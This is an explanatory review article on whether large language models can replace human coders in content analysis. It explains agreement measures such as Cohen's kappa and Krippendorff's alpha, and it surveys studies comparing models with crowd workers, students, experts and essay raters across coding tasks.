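# Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders of Meaning in Text? The Evidence and the Tests of Agreement

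## What does it mean to code a text for a construct, and how is agreement between coders measured?

Content analysis is a research method that turns texts into data. A researcher gathers newspaper articles, speeches or social media posts, writes down a set of categories, and has people read each text and assign it to a category. These people are called coders, the written definitions and rules they follow are the codebook, and the category a coder assigns to a text is its label. Political scientists, psychologists and communication scholars then count the labels, compare them across groups, or use them as a variable in a regression. The method is more than a century old. *Validity in Content Analysis* (1980) put its age at 75 years or more and traced it to journalistic debates over the quality of the mass media.

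In the last few years, researchers have begun to code texts with large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to written instructions. A researcher can give a model the codebook and collect labels for more texts than any team of readers could get through. Whether those labels can replace a person's depends on how good the person's labels are and on how the two sets are compared. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) starts from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff's definition of content analysis as making "replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts of their use. A set of labels can meet one of these two standards, replicability and validity, without meeting the other.

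### From a concept to a label

A construct is an abstract property that a reader has to infer from a text because it can't be read off particular words. Examples include whether a remark is sarcastic, whether its author is lonely, and whether a politician is moralizing. Checking whether a speech contains the word "justice" takes no such inference, so two readers, or a short script, will give the same answer every time.

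Moral rhetoric is a good example because its vocabulary is misleading. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) looked for moralizations in German texts from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, court reports and letters to the editor. They defined a moralization as a passage that invokes a moral value, makes a demand, and uses the value as an argument for the demand. A call to give up meat because animals suffer for it meets all three conditions. So does a complaint that women still earn less than men although the constitution promises equality. Here the demand, that women should receive equal pay, is implicit, so the coder has to infer it, and the codebook requires coders to write it out as a sentence.

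Becker and colleagues built a dictionary of 3,000 words that hint at morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt", and searched large text collections for passages containing at least one of them. In the parts of the corpus set aside for training and developing classifiers, only 18% of the passages were labeled "moralization". For example, a passage that attacks a mayor for keeping quiet about child poverty while championing prestige projects is a moralization, but one reporting that researchers collected data on child poverty is not, even though both contain the same moral phrase.

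In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels that lead from an idea to a label. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word such as "moralizing" or "democracy". The second is the systematized concept, the one meaning that a researcher picks and defines explicitly. The third is the indicators, meaning the procedure for scoring cases (here, the codebook and the way coders apply it). The fourth is the scores, which in text coding are the labels. Someone who objects that real moralizing is always preachy, and that the Heidelberg definition is too wide, is disputing the concept. Adcock and Collier want researchers to keep such disputes separate from the question of measurement, which is whether the labels capture the definition the researcher adopted.

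### Who does the coding

Research teams use subject experts, trained coders who have practised with the codebook, and crowd workers recruited online for short, low-paid tasks. Becker and colleagues had two people with a background in linguistics judge every passage independently. An expert from the team then decided the cases on which the two disagreed, a step called adjudication.

*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) uses a codebook based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. A further category, "thin morality", covers moral judgements that fit none of the six. Twenty-seven undergraduates spent two months on lectures, readings, discussions and practice coding, with regular checks of agreement. The team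 then kept the five best, partly based on how well they agreed with the others, and these five did most of the coding of 16,123 Reddit comments. Selecting coders this way raises agreement, so the resulting figures describe unusually like-minded coders rather than everyone who might use the codebook.

In the early stages of training, Trager and colleagues let coders discuss their disagreements and sometimes change a label, but warned that pushing for maximum agreement would suppress real variation in how people read moral language. They told coders to aim for consistency without ignoring their own judgement. The codebook of *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a related Chinese project, gives similar advice that coders need shared rules of thumb "without fabricating agreement". It also distinguishes explicit coding, which sticks to the literal text, from implicit coding, which allows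 inferences about what the author meant. Every codebook for a construct has to decide how much inference to allow, because coders who lean towards the literal will miss hints, while those who lean towards inference will find intentions the author never had.

Nakamura and colleagues, three doctoral students trained in political science, compared people with models. They coded the same texts from the same codebooks without discussing hard cases. They reasoned that coders who talk develop a shared interpretation that isn't in the codebook, so a model working from the codebook alone would never have it.

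Becker and colleagues found evidence of such unwritten knowledge when they gave five coders the same detailed instructions and the same 150 passages. Two student assistants with a few months on the project labelled 23 to 24% of the passages as moralizations, while three more experienced researchers labelled 38% on average. In the corpus's reference labels, the human labels that a study treats as correct, 73 of the 150 passages (49%) were moralizations. The students' everyday notion of moralizing was narrower than the project's definition, and the written instructions did not eliminate the difference.

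Crowd workers have less training than the students and less reason to pay attention, and Nakamura and colleagues describe their labels as generally noisier. Researchers use crowd workers because they are cheap and numerous. A finding that a model "beats human coders" is much stronger if the humans had spent two months on the codebook than if they were crowd workers.

### How a model codes

Researchers give a model its instructions in a prompt, which usually contains the definition, the categories, the rules for borderline cases, the passage and the form the answer should take. The model returns text, and a rule or a small program turns that text into a label. Nakamura and colleagues used a template with seven parts: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, a description of the study and its data, definitions of the categories, classification rules, the exact wording of the labels,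 and an instruction to reason step by step. They gave the human coders the same codebooks.

Prompts differ most visibly in whether they include worked examples. A zero-shot prompt has none, while a few-shot prompt includes several passages with their correct labels, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its internal parameters. Becker and colleagues wrote seven versions of their prompt, from a bare instruction to a near copy of their codebook, some with ten examples and some with a request to explain the decision. They ran each version on five models from 2024 and 2025, which produced 35 labels for every passage. Each combination of model, version, prompt, settings and rule for reading the answer is a separate configuration, and its results apply only to that configuration. A claim such as "GPT-5 mini codes moral rhetoric well" is therefore incomplete unless it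 specifies the prompt.

In their results, the detailed definition improved most consistently on the bare instruction. Examples and forced explanations did not reliably help. The result for examples is a little surprising, since human coders rely heavily on them in training.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far the labels stay the same when another coder, or the same coder on another day, repeats the work, while validity is how far they capture the construct. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, distinguish three kinds of reliability. Stability is whether the same coder produces the same data over time, reproducibility is whether different people working independently from the same instructions produce the same data within a tolerable margin of error, and accuracy is whether the data match an accepted standard.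 They consider reproducibility the strongest kind that researchers can feasibly test.

Krippendorff (2019) argues in *The Changing Landscape of Content Analysis* that meaning arises when people read, and rejects the idea that texts contain it. If so, a researcher can't check a label against a meaning inside the text. Agreement between coders matters because it helps the researcher judge whether a label reflects one coder's quirks or something that other readers also find in the text.

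Agreement between coders is a valid check only if they work separately, the texts they all code are a random sample of the texts under study, and similar coders could be found elsewhere. Two team members who wrote the codebook together and code side by side will agree, but their agreement is little evidence that anyone else would.

Adcock and Collier call measurement valid when the scores "meaningfully capture the ideas contained in the corresponding concept". They relate validity to reliability through two kinds of error. Random error makes repeated applications of a procedure give different results, which lowers reliability. Systematic error, or bias, shifts the labels in a consistent direction. Methodologists disagree about whether random error also counts against validity. Some count only bias, so noisy labels can be valid if they are right on average. Others don't consider very noisy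 labels valid, which makes reliability necessary for validity but not sufficient. Adcock and Collier leave the dispute open and concentrate on bias.

On either account, high reliability leaves room for bias. A keyword count is perfectly reliable, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that such mechanical rules are usually less valid than holistic judgement, which comes closer to the concept but depends more on the individual reader. Human coders can also share a bias. In the first round of the moralization project, the two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three experts later rechecked the test-set passages labelled "no moralization" and found another 278 moralizations, so the first round had substantially undercounted them despite respectable agreement and the use of an adjudicator.

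### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of texts to which two coders give the same label. Its weakness is that two coders would agree on some texts by chance even if they read none of them. If both answer "no" at random 90% of the time and "yes" otherwise, they will agree on 82% of the texts on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance,

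kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the coders achieve. Pe is the product of the two coders' rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no".

Krippendorff devised his alpha for a study of television violence that the US Surgeon General had commissioned, in which coders struggled to tell aggressors from victims. It works with disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form

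alpha = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. For two coders and a yes/no label it reduces to

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁).

Here d is the number of texts on which the coders differ, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels from both coders together, and n is the total number of labels, which is twice the number of texts. In a small example from Krippendorff, two coders agree on six texts out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095.

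Suppose two coders label 100 texts for moral rhetoric. Both say "yes" to 5 texts and both say "no" to 85. Only the first coder says "yes" to another 5, and only the second says "yes" to the remaining 5. They agree on 90% of the texts. Each coder said "yes" to 10 texts, so chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Alpha uses all 200 labels, of which 20 are "yes" and 180 are "no". With 10 texts in dispute, alpha is 1 − (199 × 10) / (180 × 20) = 0.45. If each coder had said "yes" to half the texts, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa and an alpha of about 0.80.

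| 100 texts, two coders | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Even split | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Second coder always says "no" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 |

With a rare category, nearly all the agreement is on texts that obviously lack the property. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so the coders' 90% is 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. With an even split, chance would produce 50%, and the same 90% is 40 points above chance, out of a possible 50. In the last row, a coder who has stopped reading also reaches 90%, but alpha falls slightly below zero, which shows why the correction for chance is worth having. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) interprets negative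 values as a sign of systematic disagreement. Krippendorff compares data without variation to a television screen that shows a single colour, which everyone agrees about but which carries no information.

Moral language is rare even when researchers select for it. Trager and colleagues filled half of their sample with comments that scored high on a list of moral words, but a majority of coders found purity concerns in only 323 of 16,123 comments, about 2%. Most of their kappas are low as a result, so they also report a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, on which agreement looks medium to high. For two coders and two categories, the adjusted kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so all three rows of the table would score 0.80, including the one with the coder who always says "no". In this case it equals an older coefficient, Bennett's S, which Hayes and Krippendorff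 reject because rarely used categories inflate it.

The adjustment addresses a real problem, which is that a few labels can change the coefficient substantially when few texts are positive. If the coders in the first row had both said "yes" to two of the texts they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59. The same change in the even split would raise it only from 0.80 to 0.84. But the low value in the first row also reflects real disagreement, since the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 texts that at least one of them called moral. Those texts matter most in a study of moral rhetoric, so a larger sample is a better remedy than adjusting the coefficient.

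Kappa and alpha are nearly equal in the table because the two coders say "yes" equally often, or almost. The two measures differ more when one coder says "yes" more often than the other. For example, two coders might agree on 80 of 100 texts and assign 40 "yes" labels in total. If each assigns 20, kappa is 0.375. If one assigns 10 and the other 30, kappa rises to 0.41, although the coders now disagree about how common moral rhetoric is. Alpha is 0.38 in both cases because it calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of both coders. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa for this increase. They also prefer alpha because it accepts any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales, whereas Cohen's kappa in its basic form handles two coders and unordered categories.

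Studies of models often report precision, recall and F1 instead, which treat one set of labels as the reference. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "yes" labels that are also "yes" in the model's output. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. If the first coder's labels are the reference and the second coder is the model, all three measures equal 0.50 in the rare-category example and 0.90 in the even split. Unlike percent agreement, they leave out the texts that both label "no".

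F1 can also hide the trade-off between precision and recall. Becker and colleagues found that detailed prompts raised precision and lowered recall, while prompts with examples did the reverse. Researchers need high recall to catch every moralizing passage for later review, and high precision to analyse only genuine cases. The effect of examples also varies between models. In a later version of their paper, Trager and colleagues tested two small open models from 2024, Llama and Ministral. In tests of one category at a time, adding five examples lowered Llama's F1 for equality from 0.29 to 0.21 and raised Ministral's from 0.25 to 0.33.

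Coders' scores can be perfectly correlated even if the coders never agree. If one coder scores three texts 1, 2 and 3 for moral intensity and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores is exactly 0. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize Cronbach's alpha, a similarly named statistic from psychological testing, for the same reason. It measures whether coders are consistent with one another but is insensitive to how far they agree. A correlation may be enough for a study that only needs to rank texts, but it does not support a claim that 30% of speeches moralize.

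The customary standard for alpha, from Krippendorff's textbook, is at least 0.80, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Tutorials tend to treat the lower figure as a pass mark. *Inter-Coder Agreement*, an online guide to the calculation, finds an alpha of 0.634 in its example and notes that it falls short of the cut-off. Neither threshold has a mathematical basis. Hayes and Krippendorff let the required minimum depend on the research problem, and treat the observed alpha as an estimate with a margin of error. In their example, five coders read 40 newspaper articles and rated how strong a political challenger looked, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The probability that the true value lay below 0.70 was about 1%, and the probability that it lay below 0.80 was 95%, so the labels very likely meet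 a minimum of 0.70 but not one of 0.80. When Hayes and Krippendorff treated the ratings as unordered categories, so that all disagreements counted equally regardless of size, alpha dropped to 0.48.

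## How closely do language models agree with human coders, and on which constructs?

The claim that language models code texts better than people dates from 2023. Researchers have since compared models with crowd workers, students, trained coders, subject experts and essay markers, on tasks ranging from identifying a topic to recognizing irony. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from who the human coders were and how well they agreed with one another.

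### The first claims, 2023 and 2024

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Most of the tasks concerned content moderation, the removal or flagging of posts by platforms. Coders decided whether a text was about moderation, which topic it raised, what stance it took on a US internet law, and whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution. The reference labels came from political science students whom the team had trained. GPT-3.5 matched these labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did, at about a thirtieth of the price.

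The absolute figures were less impressive than the gap. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a text was about content moderation for 81% of the news articles, 70% of the older tweets and 59% of the tweets from 2023, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. These figures probably exclude many of the hardest texts, because Gilardi and colleagues counted only texts on which two students agreed. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average.

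Gilardi and colleagues also reported higher intercoder agreement for the model than for the students. Two runs of GPT-3.5 gave the same label to 91% of the texts, or 97% when the output was set to be less random, while two students agreed on 79% and two crowd workers on 56%. But agreement between two runs of one model is a measure only of stability, not of the reproducibility tested by having two students code separately.

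Some models that were not among the leading ones also outperformed crowd workers. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a related study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which open models of the time, such as FLAN, labelled tweets and news articles better than Mechanical Turk workers did.

Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, had GPT-4, experts and crowd workers guess from a single tweet whether the American politician who wrote it was a Democrat or a Republican. The politician's party is a matter of record, so nobody's labels had to serve as the standard. GPT-4 was right about 93.4% of 500 tweets. The experts, three researchers with doctorates in political science or a related field, averaged 83.0%, and their majority vote was right 86.0% of the time. Ten crowd workers per tweet,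 screened with control questions, averaged 80.4%, and their most common answer was right 85.4% of the time.

Party membership is a fact about the tweet's author, though, and no codebook defines it. A simple program that counts words, trained on other tweets by the same kind of politician, reached 79.2% accuracy, nearly the crowd's average, so vocabulary alone reveals much of the answer. In the abstract, Törnberg claims that the model outperformed people in all 11 countries studied, but people coded only the American tweets.

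GPT-4 correctly classified some tweets that people got wrong, including one praising Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers attributed that tweet to a Democrat, presumably because they associate Democrats with minority rights. GPT-4 correctly answered "Republican" and, when Törnberg asked why, linked the subject to opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such explanations may be rationalizations after the fact, but the right answer still depends on an association that the tweet doesn't state.

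GPT-4 also did well against experts on more ordinary coding tasks. *Large language models as a substitute for human experts* (Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, 2025) compared GPT-4 with experts on tweets and news articles from the United States, Chile, Germany and Italy. The tasks were to code whether a text was political, how negative it was, and its sentiment and ideology. GPT-4 classified up to 95% of texts correctly, but it did worse on longer news articles and very slightly worse on texts in languages other than English.

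Studies that covered more tasks found weaker agreement. Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran thirteen models, including GPT-4, on 25 English-language social science benchmarks, 20 of them classification tasks. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, summarize Ziems and colleagues' results as fair agreement with the published human labels, but lower than that of the best smaller models trained for each task.

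High scores on public data sets may also reflect memory, because the model may have been trained on the texts and their labels. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2024) therefore used 11 data sets that were password-protected or came directly from their authors. GPT-4 repeated 27 yes/no coding tasks from these data sets. Research assistants had produced the original labels for about 41% of the tasks, experts for 37% and crowd workers for 22%.

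On 1,000 fresh texts per task, GPT-4 had a median accuracy of 0.85 and a median F1 of 0.71, with F1 ranging from 0.06 to 0.97. Precision and recall both exceeded 0.7 on eight tasks. On nine others, at least one was below 0.5, so GPT-4 missed more than half of the positive texts, or more than half of the texts it labeled positive were not, or both. Two tasks on the same collection of political speeches had F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so good performance on one construct was a poor guide to performance on another, even in the same collection.

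False positives were a bigger problem than misses, with recall higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. Some of this may be due to rare categories. Suppose a model finds 90% of the positive texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a quarter of the texts are positive, about 86% of its "yes" labels are right. If only 5% are positive, fewer than half are right, even though the model's error rates on positive and negative texts haven't changed. A low score on a rare construct may therefore be a poor measure of how well the model applies the definition, but the labels are no more usable when rarity is the cause. Rewriting the prompts improved results only slightly.

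### Students without training

Bermejo and colleagues wanted coders who were better informed than typical crowd workers, so they recruited 146 students at ESADE, a Spanish university, to read 210 newspaper articles about a program that paid off Spanish municipalities' debts to their suppliers. The students had to list the municipalities in an article, count them, say whether the article criticized the municipal government, and identify who made the criticism and who was its target. Each student normally read three articles for course credit and had to pass two attention checks. To produce the reference labels, one of the researchers coded every article, a second researcher or an assistant coded each one independently, and the group settled the differences.

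Bermejo and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four scored higher than the students on all five tasks, though GPT-3.5's lead in identifying the critic was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. The better half of the students scored about as well as GPT-3.5 but below the other three models.

What we can conclude about models from this result depends on how well the students coded, and they coded the interpretive tasks poorly. Two students who read the same article agreed on whether it contained criticism only 58% of the time. They agreed on the source of the criticism 37% of the time and on its target 35% of the time. The two people who produced the reference labels agreed 91%, 84% and 84% of the time on the same three questions. The students knew Spanish politics, but they were untrained, and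 half of them finished all three articles in under 18 minutes.

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference labels on at least 70% of the articles for the three tasks in which everyone had the same guidelines. The reference coders matched each other on 82 to 91% of articles. The best models of mid-2024 thus fell between untrained readers and the experts, closer to the experts. Scoring was lenient for the critic and the target, because an article could have several correct answers and any one of them counted as a match.

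Newer versions of a model did not always do better. Bermejo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 again after OpenAI had updated it, and its scores on the three tasks about criticism fell.

### Coders who have only the codebook

Nakamura and colleagues argue that newer models and people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, meaning that models agree with people about as much as people agree with one another. This is a weaker claim than saying that models code better than people. They took 13 articles published between 2018 and 2025 in three leading political science journals, and added a study of climate change as a security issue at the United Nations, which they expected to be hard for models because the concept is specialized and rare in training data. From each study they chose one concept, framed it as a yes/no question and drew 100 texts at random from the original corpus.

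Thirteen models labelled every text. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small open model from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5 from April 2026. The three researchers labelled the same texts separately. Since most of the original studies had not published their coding instructions, the team used GPT-5.5 to draft codebooks from the descriptions in the articles, then checked and corrected the drafts. The researchers agreed with one another as follows:

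| Concept | Alpha among the three coders | Average agreement between two coders |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 99% |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 93% |
| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 88% |
| Finance | 0.64 | 86% |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 85% |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 87% |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 72% |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 89% |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 85% |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 90% |
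| Art of rulership | 0.36 | 75% |
| Adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 64% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | 0.22 | 70% |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 53% |

Only three of the fourteen concepts reach an alpha of 0.667, the minimum in Krippendorff's textbook for even tentative conclusions, and only negative campaigning passes 0.80. This is partly because some categories are rare. Fewer than 14% of the labels were positive for climate security, Western dysfunction, fund allocation and commercial issues, so alpha is low even though raw agreement is high. Rarity doesn't explain the low alpha for emotive rhetoric, on which two coders agreed only slightly more than half the time.

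Nakamura and colleagues split the studies by whether agreement among the human coders was above or below an alpha of 0.4. In the seven more reliable studies, the humans' alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the humans at an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The models agreed less with the humans when the humans agreed less with each other, which Nakamura and colleagues attribute to ambiguous texts and codebooks.

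The word "comparable" describes a wide range of results here, and models matched people most easily where people agreed least with one another. Where people agreed reasonably well, some models fell clearly short of them (0.47 against 0.61). Where people hardly agreed, all but the oldest model matched or exceeded them.

A model can agree with human coders more than they agree with one another if it makes fewer errors than they do. Suppose each text has one right label out of two, and each coder independently chooses it 80% of the time. Two coders then agree on 68% of the texts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with each coder on 68%, while a model that is always right agrees with each on 80%. Under these assumptions, a model that matches the agreement among humans makes about as many errors as one of the coders, which could be a lot for a concept with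 an alpha of 0.28. The arithmetic ignores the fact that real coders share some of their mistakes.

By the same arithmetic, a perfect model would score 80% against these coders, and a model could score higher only by copying their mistakes. This limit may be one reason why Nakamura and colleagues found that recent medium-sized and large models performed similarly, and that open models performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The alternative is that better models are no longer better at this kind of coding.

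The human coders were the researchers themselves, so they knew what the study was for. They were not specialists in all 14 subjects and, by design, had no training, practice round or discussion of difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably understate what a trained team would achieve, and that the study doesn't compare models with trained expert coders. The study therefore shows that a model can match people who have read the same instructions once, but not whether it would match a team like the one behind the Reddit corpus on moral language, whose coders trained for two months.

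The crowd workers did worst. Nakamura and colleagues assigned each of 165 Americans to one study and asked them to code 20 texts, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The crowd's alpha with the three researchers was below the models' in both groups of studies. For two studies, the team also recruited specialists, people with some training in the subject. In those studies, crowd workers gave the same label as the researchers for 66% of the easier texts, compared with 96% for the models. The selection of texts favors the models here, since a text counted as easy only if the models agreed about it. But the specialists agreed with each other on 93% of the same texts, which suggests that the crowd workers missed meaning that trained readers could identify.

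### Experts and professional raters

The specialists were five political scientists with doctorates who work on climate security or fiscal policy. On the easier texts, they agreed with one another 93% of the time and with the models 90% of the time. On the texts on which the models disagreed, the specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time and with the models 56% of the time. The models agreed with the specialists nearly as often as the specialists agreed with each other, but the comparison covers only 40 texts and two concepts.

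A further check used the original codebooks of three other studies, so its results cannot be explained by instructions drafted by GPT-5.5 suiting models better than people. In a three-category task from 2016, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, compared with 0.45 among the coders themselves. For nostalgia in political language, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and the open model Gemma 3 27B 0.57, compared with 0.56 among the original coders. Weaker models did not consistently reach these levels.

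The third codebook sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the three researchers. This is the best result for models in the study. However, the Pakistani data date from 2015 and other researchers have since reanalysed them, so the models may have memorized them. Pangakis and Wolken used password-protected archives because of this concern.

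Experts' judgments can also be the standard for how well models score whole documents. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) had models read party manifestos, summarize what each one said about an issue, and place the party on a scale. The issues were economic policy, social policy, immigration, European integration, the environment and decentralization. The models' scores typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys in which experts had placed the parties. Benoit and colleagues put this close to the correlation expected between two independent expert surveys. Scores from a repeat run three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first, and open models gave consistent results.

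This is strong evidence that models can put parties in the right order, but weaker evidence about how well they code text. A correlation would not reveal a constant bias to the left, and a score for a long manifesto can be right even if the model misreads some of its passages. The surveyed experts were also judging the parties themselves, and they knew much more about them than the manifestos state. The scores diverged on decentralization, and Benoit and colleagues suggest that parties keep unpopular positions on this issue out of their manifestos. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if the models had misread those passages. No expert survey covers coalition agreements, but the models' estimates for them fitted theoretical predictions about where policy should fall between the partners better than traditional hand-coding did.

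Agreement is much more uneven in essay marking, where the human raters are professionals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. They could record quadratic weighted kappa for 38 of them. This is a version of kappa for ordered scores in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and most were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70, the level that researchers at the testing company ETS have recommended for agreement between automated and human scores.

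Li and colleagues did not calculate an average because the studies reported their results too differently. Some gave only their best value, while others gave a range across many prompts. Results could vary as much within a study as between studies. In one study, weighted kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, so the synthesis mostly describes models from 2022 to 2024. Agreement tended to be higher for GPT-4, for prompts with a detailed marking scheme and sample essays, and for well-known public essay collections. The higher agreement on public collections could again be partly due to the models having memorized material from them, rather than to skill alone.

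### Constructs that models code well and badly

Agreement among human coders is a useful but fallible guide to how well a model will do. Nakamura and colleagues' studies show this pattern, and Gilardi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between the students' agreement on a task and GPT-3.5's accuracy on it. However, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026), which reviews the literature, cites work by Goodall and colleagues (2026) on hundreds of ethnographic excerpts, in which models were far from accurate enough even for features on which human coders agreed strongly.

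Agreement is harder to predict from the name of a construct. In the table of 14 concepts, taxes, fiscal policy and finance are near the top, as expected for topics with their own vocabulary, and emotive rhetoric is at the bottom. But negative campaigning, which requires judging how one side treats another, comes first, and smoking ban enforcement, which sounds concrete, comes second to last. Nakamura and colleagues raised the human coders' alpha for one of the weak concepts, an adversary's domestic politics, from about 0.27 to 0.64 by rewriting the codebook, so a low figure can reflect the instructions as much as the construct.

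Agreement seems to depend more on whether the text itself contains the evidence for the label. In one study from Bermejo and colleagues' overview, GPT-3.5 searched 10,000 Reddit posts about a cannabis product for reports of side effects, and it agreed with trained biomedical coders on 94.4% of the posts. Users who feel sick after taking something usually say so explicitly. In another study from the overview, ChatGPT agreed with the original labels on 80% of tweets that expressed hatred only by implication.

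Pangakis and Wolken found a similar difference among their 27 tasks. GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarizing a text. It did badly when it had to tell national, racial and religious identities apart, which takes cultural knowledge, or infer what was going on in a conversation. Missing context alone can't explain this, because GPT-4 supplied much of the missing context about Democrats and Republicans in Törnberg's study. A model can learn that context from the enormous amount people have written about the two parties, but what two people said to each other before a passage begins may not be recorded anywhere.

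Halterman and Keith (2026), cited by Nakamura and colleagues, also found that models can struggle to follow political science codebooks that define complex constructs for a particular project. A model trained on thousands of everyday uses of a word may apply its everyday meaning instead of the researchers' definition. The student assistants in the German moralization project similarly relied on the everyday meaning when they labelled too few passages as moralizing.

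Results on sarcasm can depend heavily on the choice of model and texts. The first part of Haman's public benchmark, ContentBench, consists of 1,000 social media posts about academic research, invented by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haman kept a post only if these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 independently gave it the same one of five labels: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral question or description of a procedure. Haman then checked all the labels for obvious errors and, in September 2025, tested 59 cheaper models on the posts.

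On a balanced set of 500 posts, the models' average recall was between 0.93 and 0.96 for each of the four literal categories, but 0.52 for sarcasm. Recall for sarcasm varied widely. A quarter of the models found 14% or less of the sarcastic posts, and another quarter found at least 92.5%. One post effusively praises a mindfulness exercise that raised test scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognized it as mockery, and the others took it for praise. The best models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, matched about 99% of all the labels and could code 50,000 posts for about five dollars. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on an ordinary computer, found 4% of the sarcasm in a second, harder set of 500 posts.

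Haman concludes that older findings that models are weak at interpretation, based on GPT-3.5 and similar systems, may no longer hold. The evidence supports this for clear-cut sarcasm. But no human coders took part, so the 99% is agreement with three stronger models, two of which had written the posts, and it covers only posts on which all three agreed. GPT-3.5 failed on the harder set because Haman had filled it with posts that GPT-3.5 got wrong. On the balanced set, GPT-3.5 reached 79.6%.

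Bojić and colleagues (2025) gave 100 short English texts from existing collections to 33 trained annotators and seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Bermejo and colleagues' summary, agreement within each group was about 0.25 on sarcasm and 0.95 on sentiment. The models agreed with one another more than the people did on political leaning (0.80 against 0.55) and emotional intensity (0.85 against 0.65). Higher agreement among models doesn't show that they are right, since models trained on similar text may share errors.

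Both results on sarcasm can be true. Haman's posts pair exaggerated praise with weak evidence, so a reader who notices that the evidence is weak can recognize the sarcasm. Whether a stranger's real remark is sarcastic often depends on who said it and to whom, which isolated sentences leave out. A stronger model can learn to recognize a 0.8-point gain as weak evidence, but it can't recover context or tone of voice that is missing from the data.

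Results also conflict for frames, the angles from which texts present issues. In 2023, GPT-3.5 identified frames better than crowd workers did, but Haman's review cites a study by Kunjar and colleagues (2025) in which models consistently did worse than human coders. The choice of human coders may again explain the difference, since only the GPT-3.5 study used crowd workers as the comparison.

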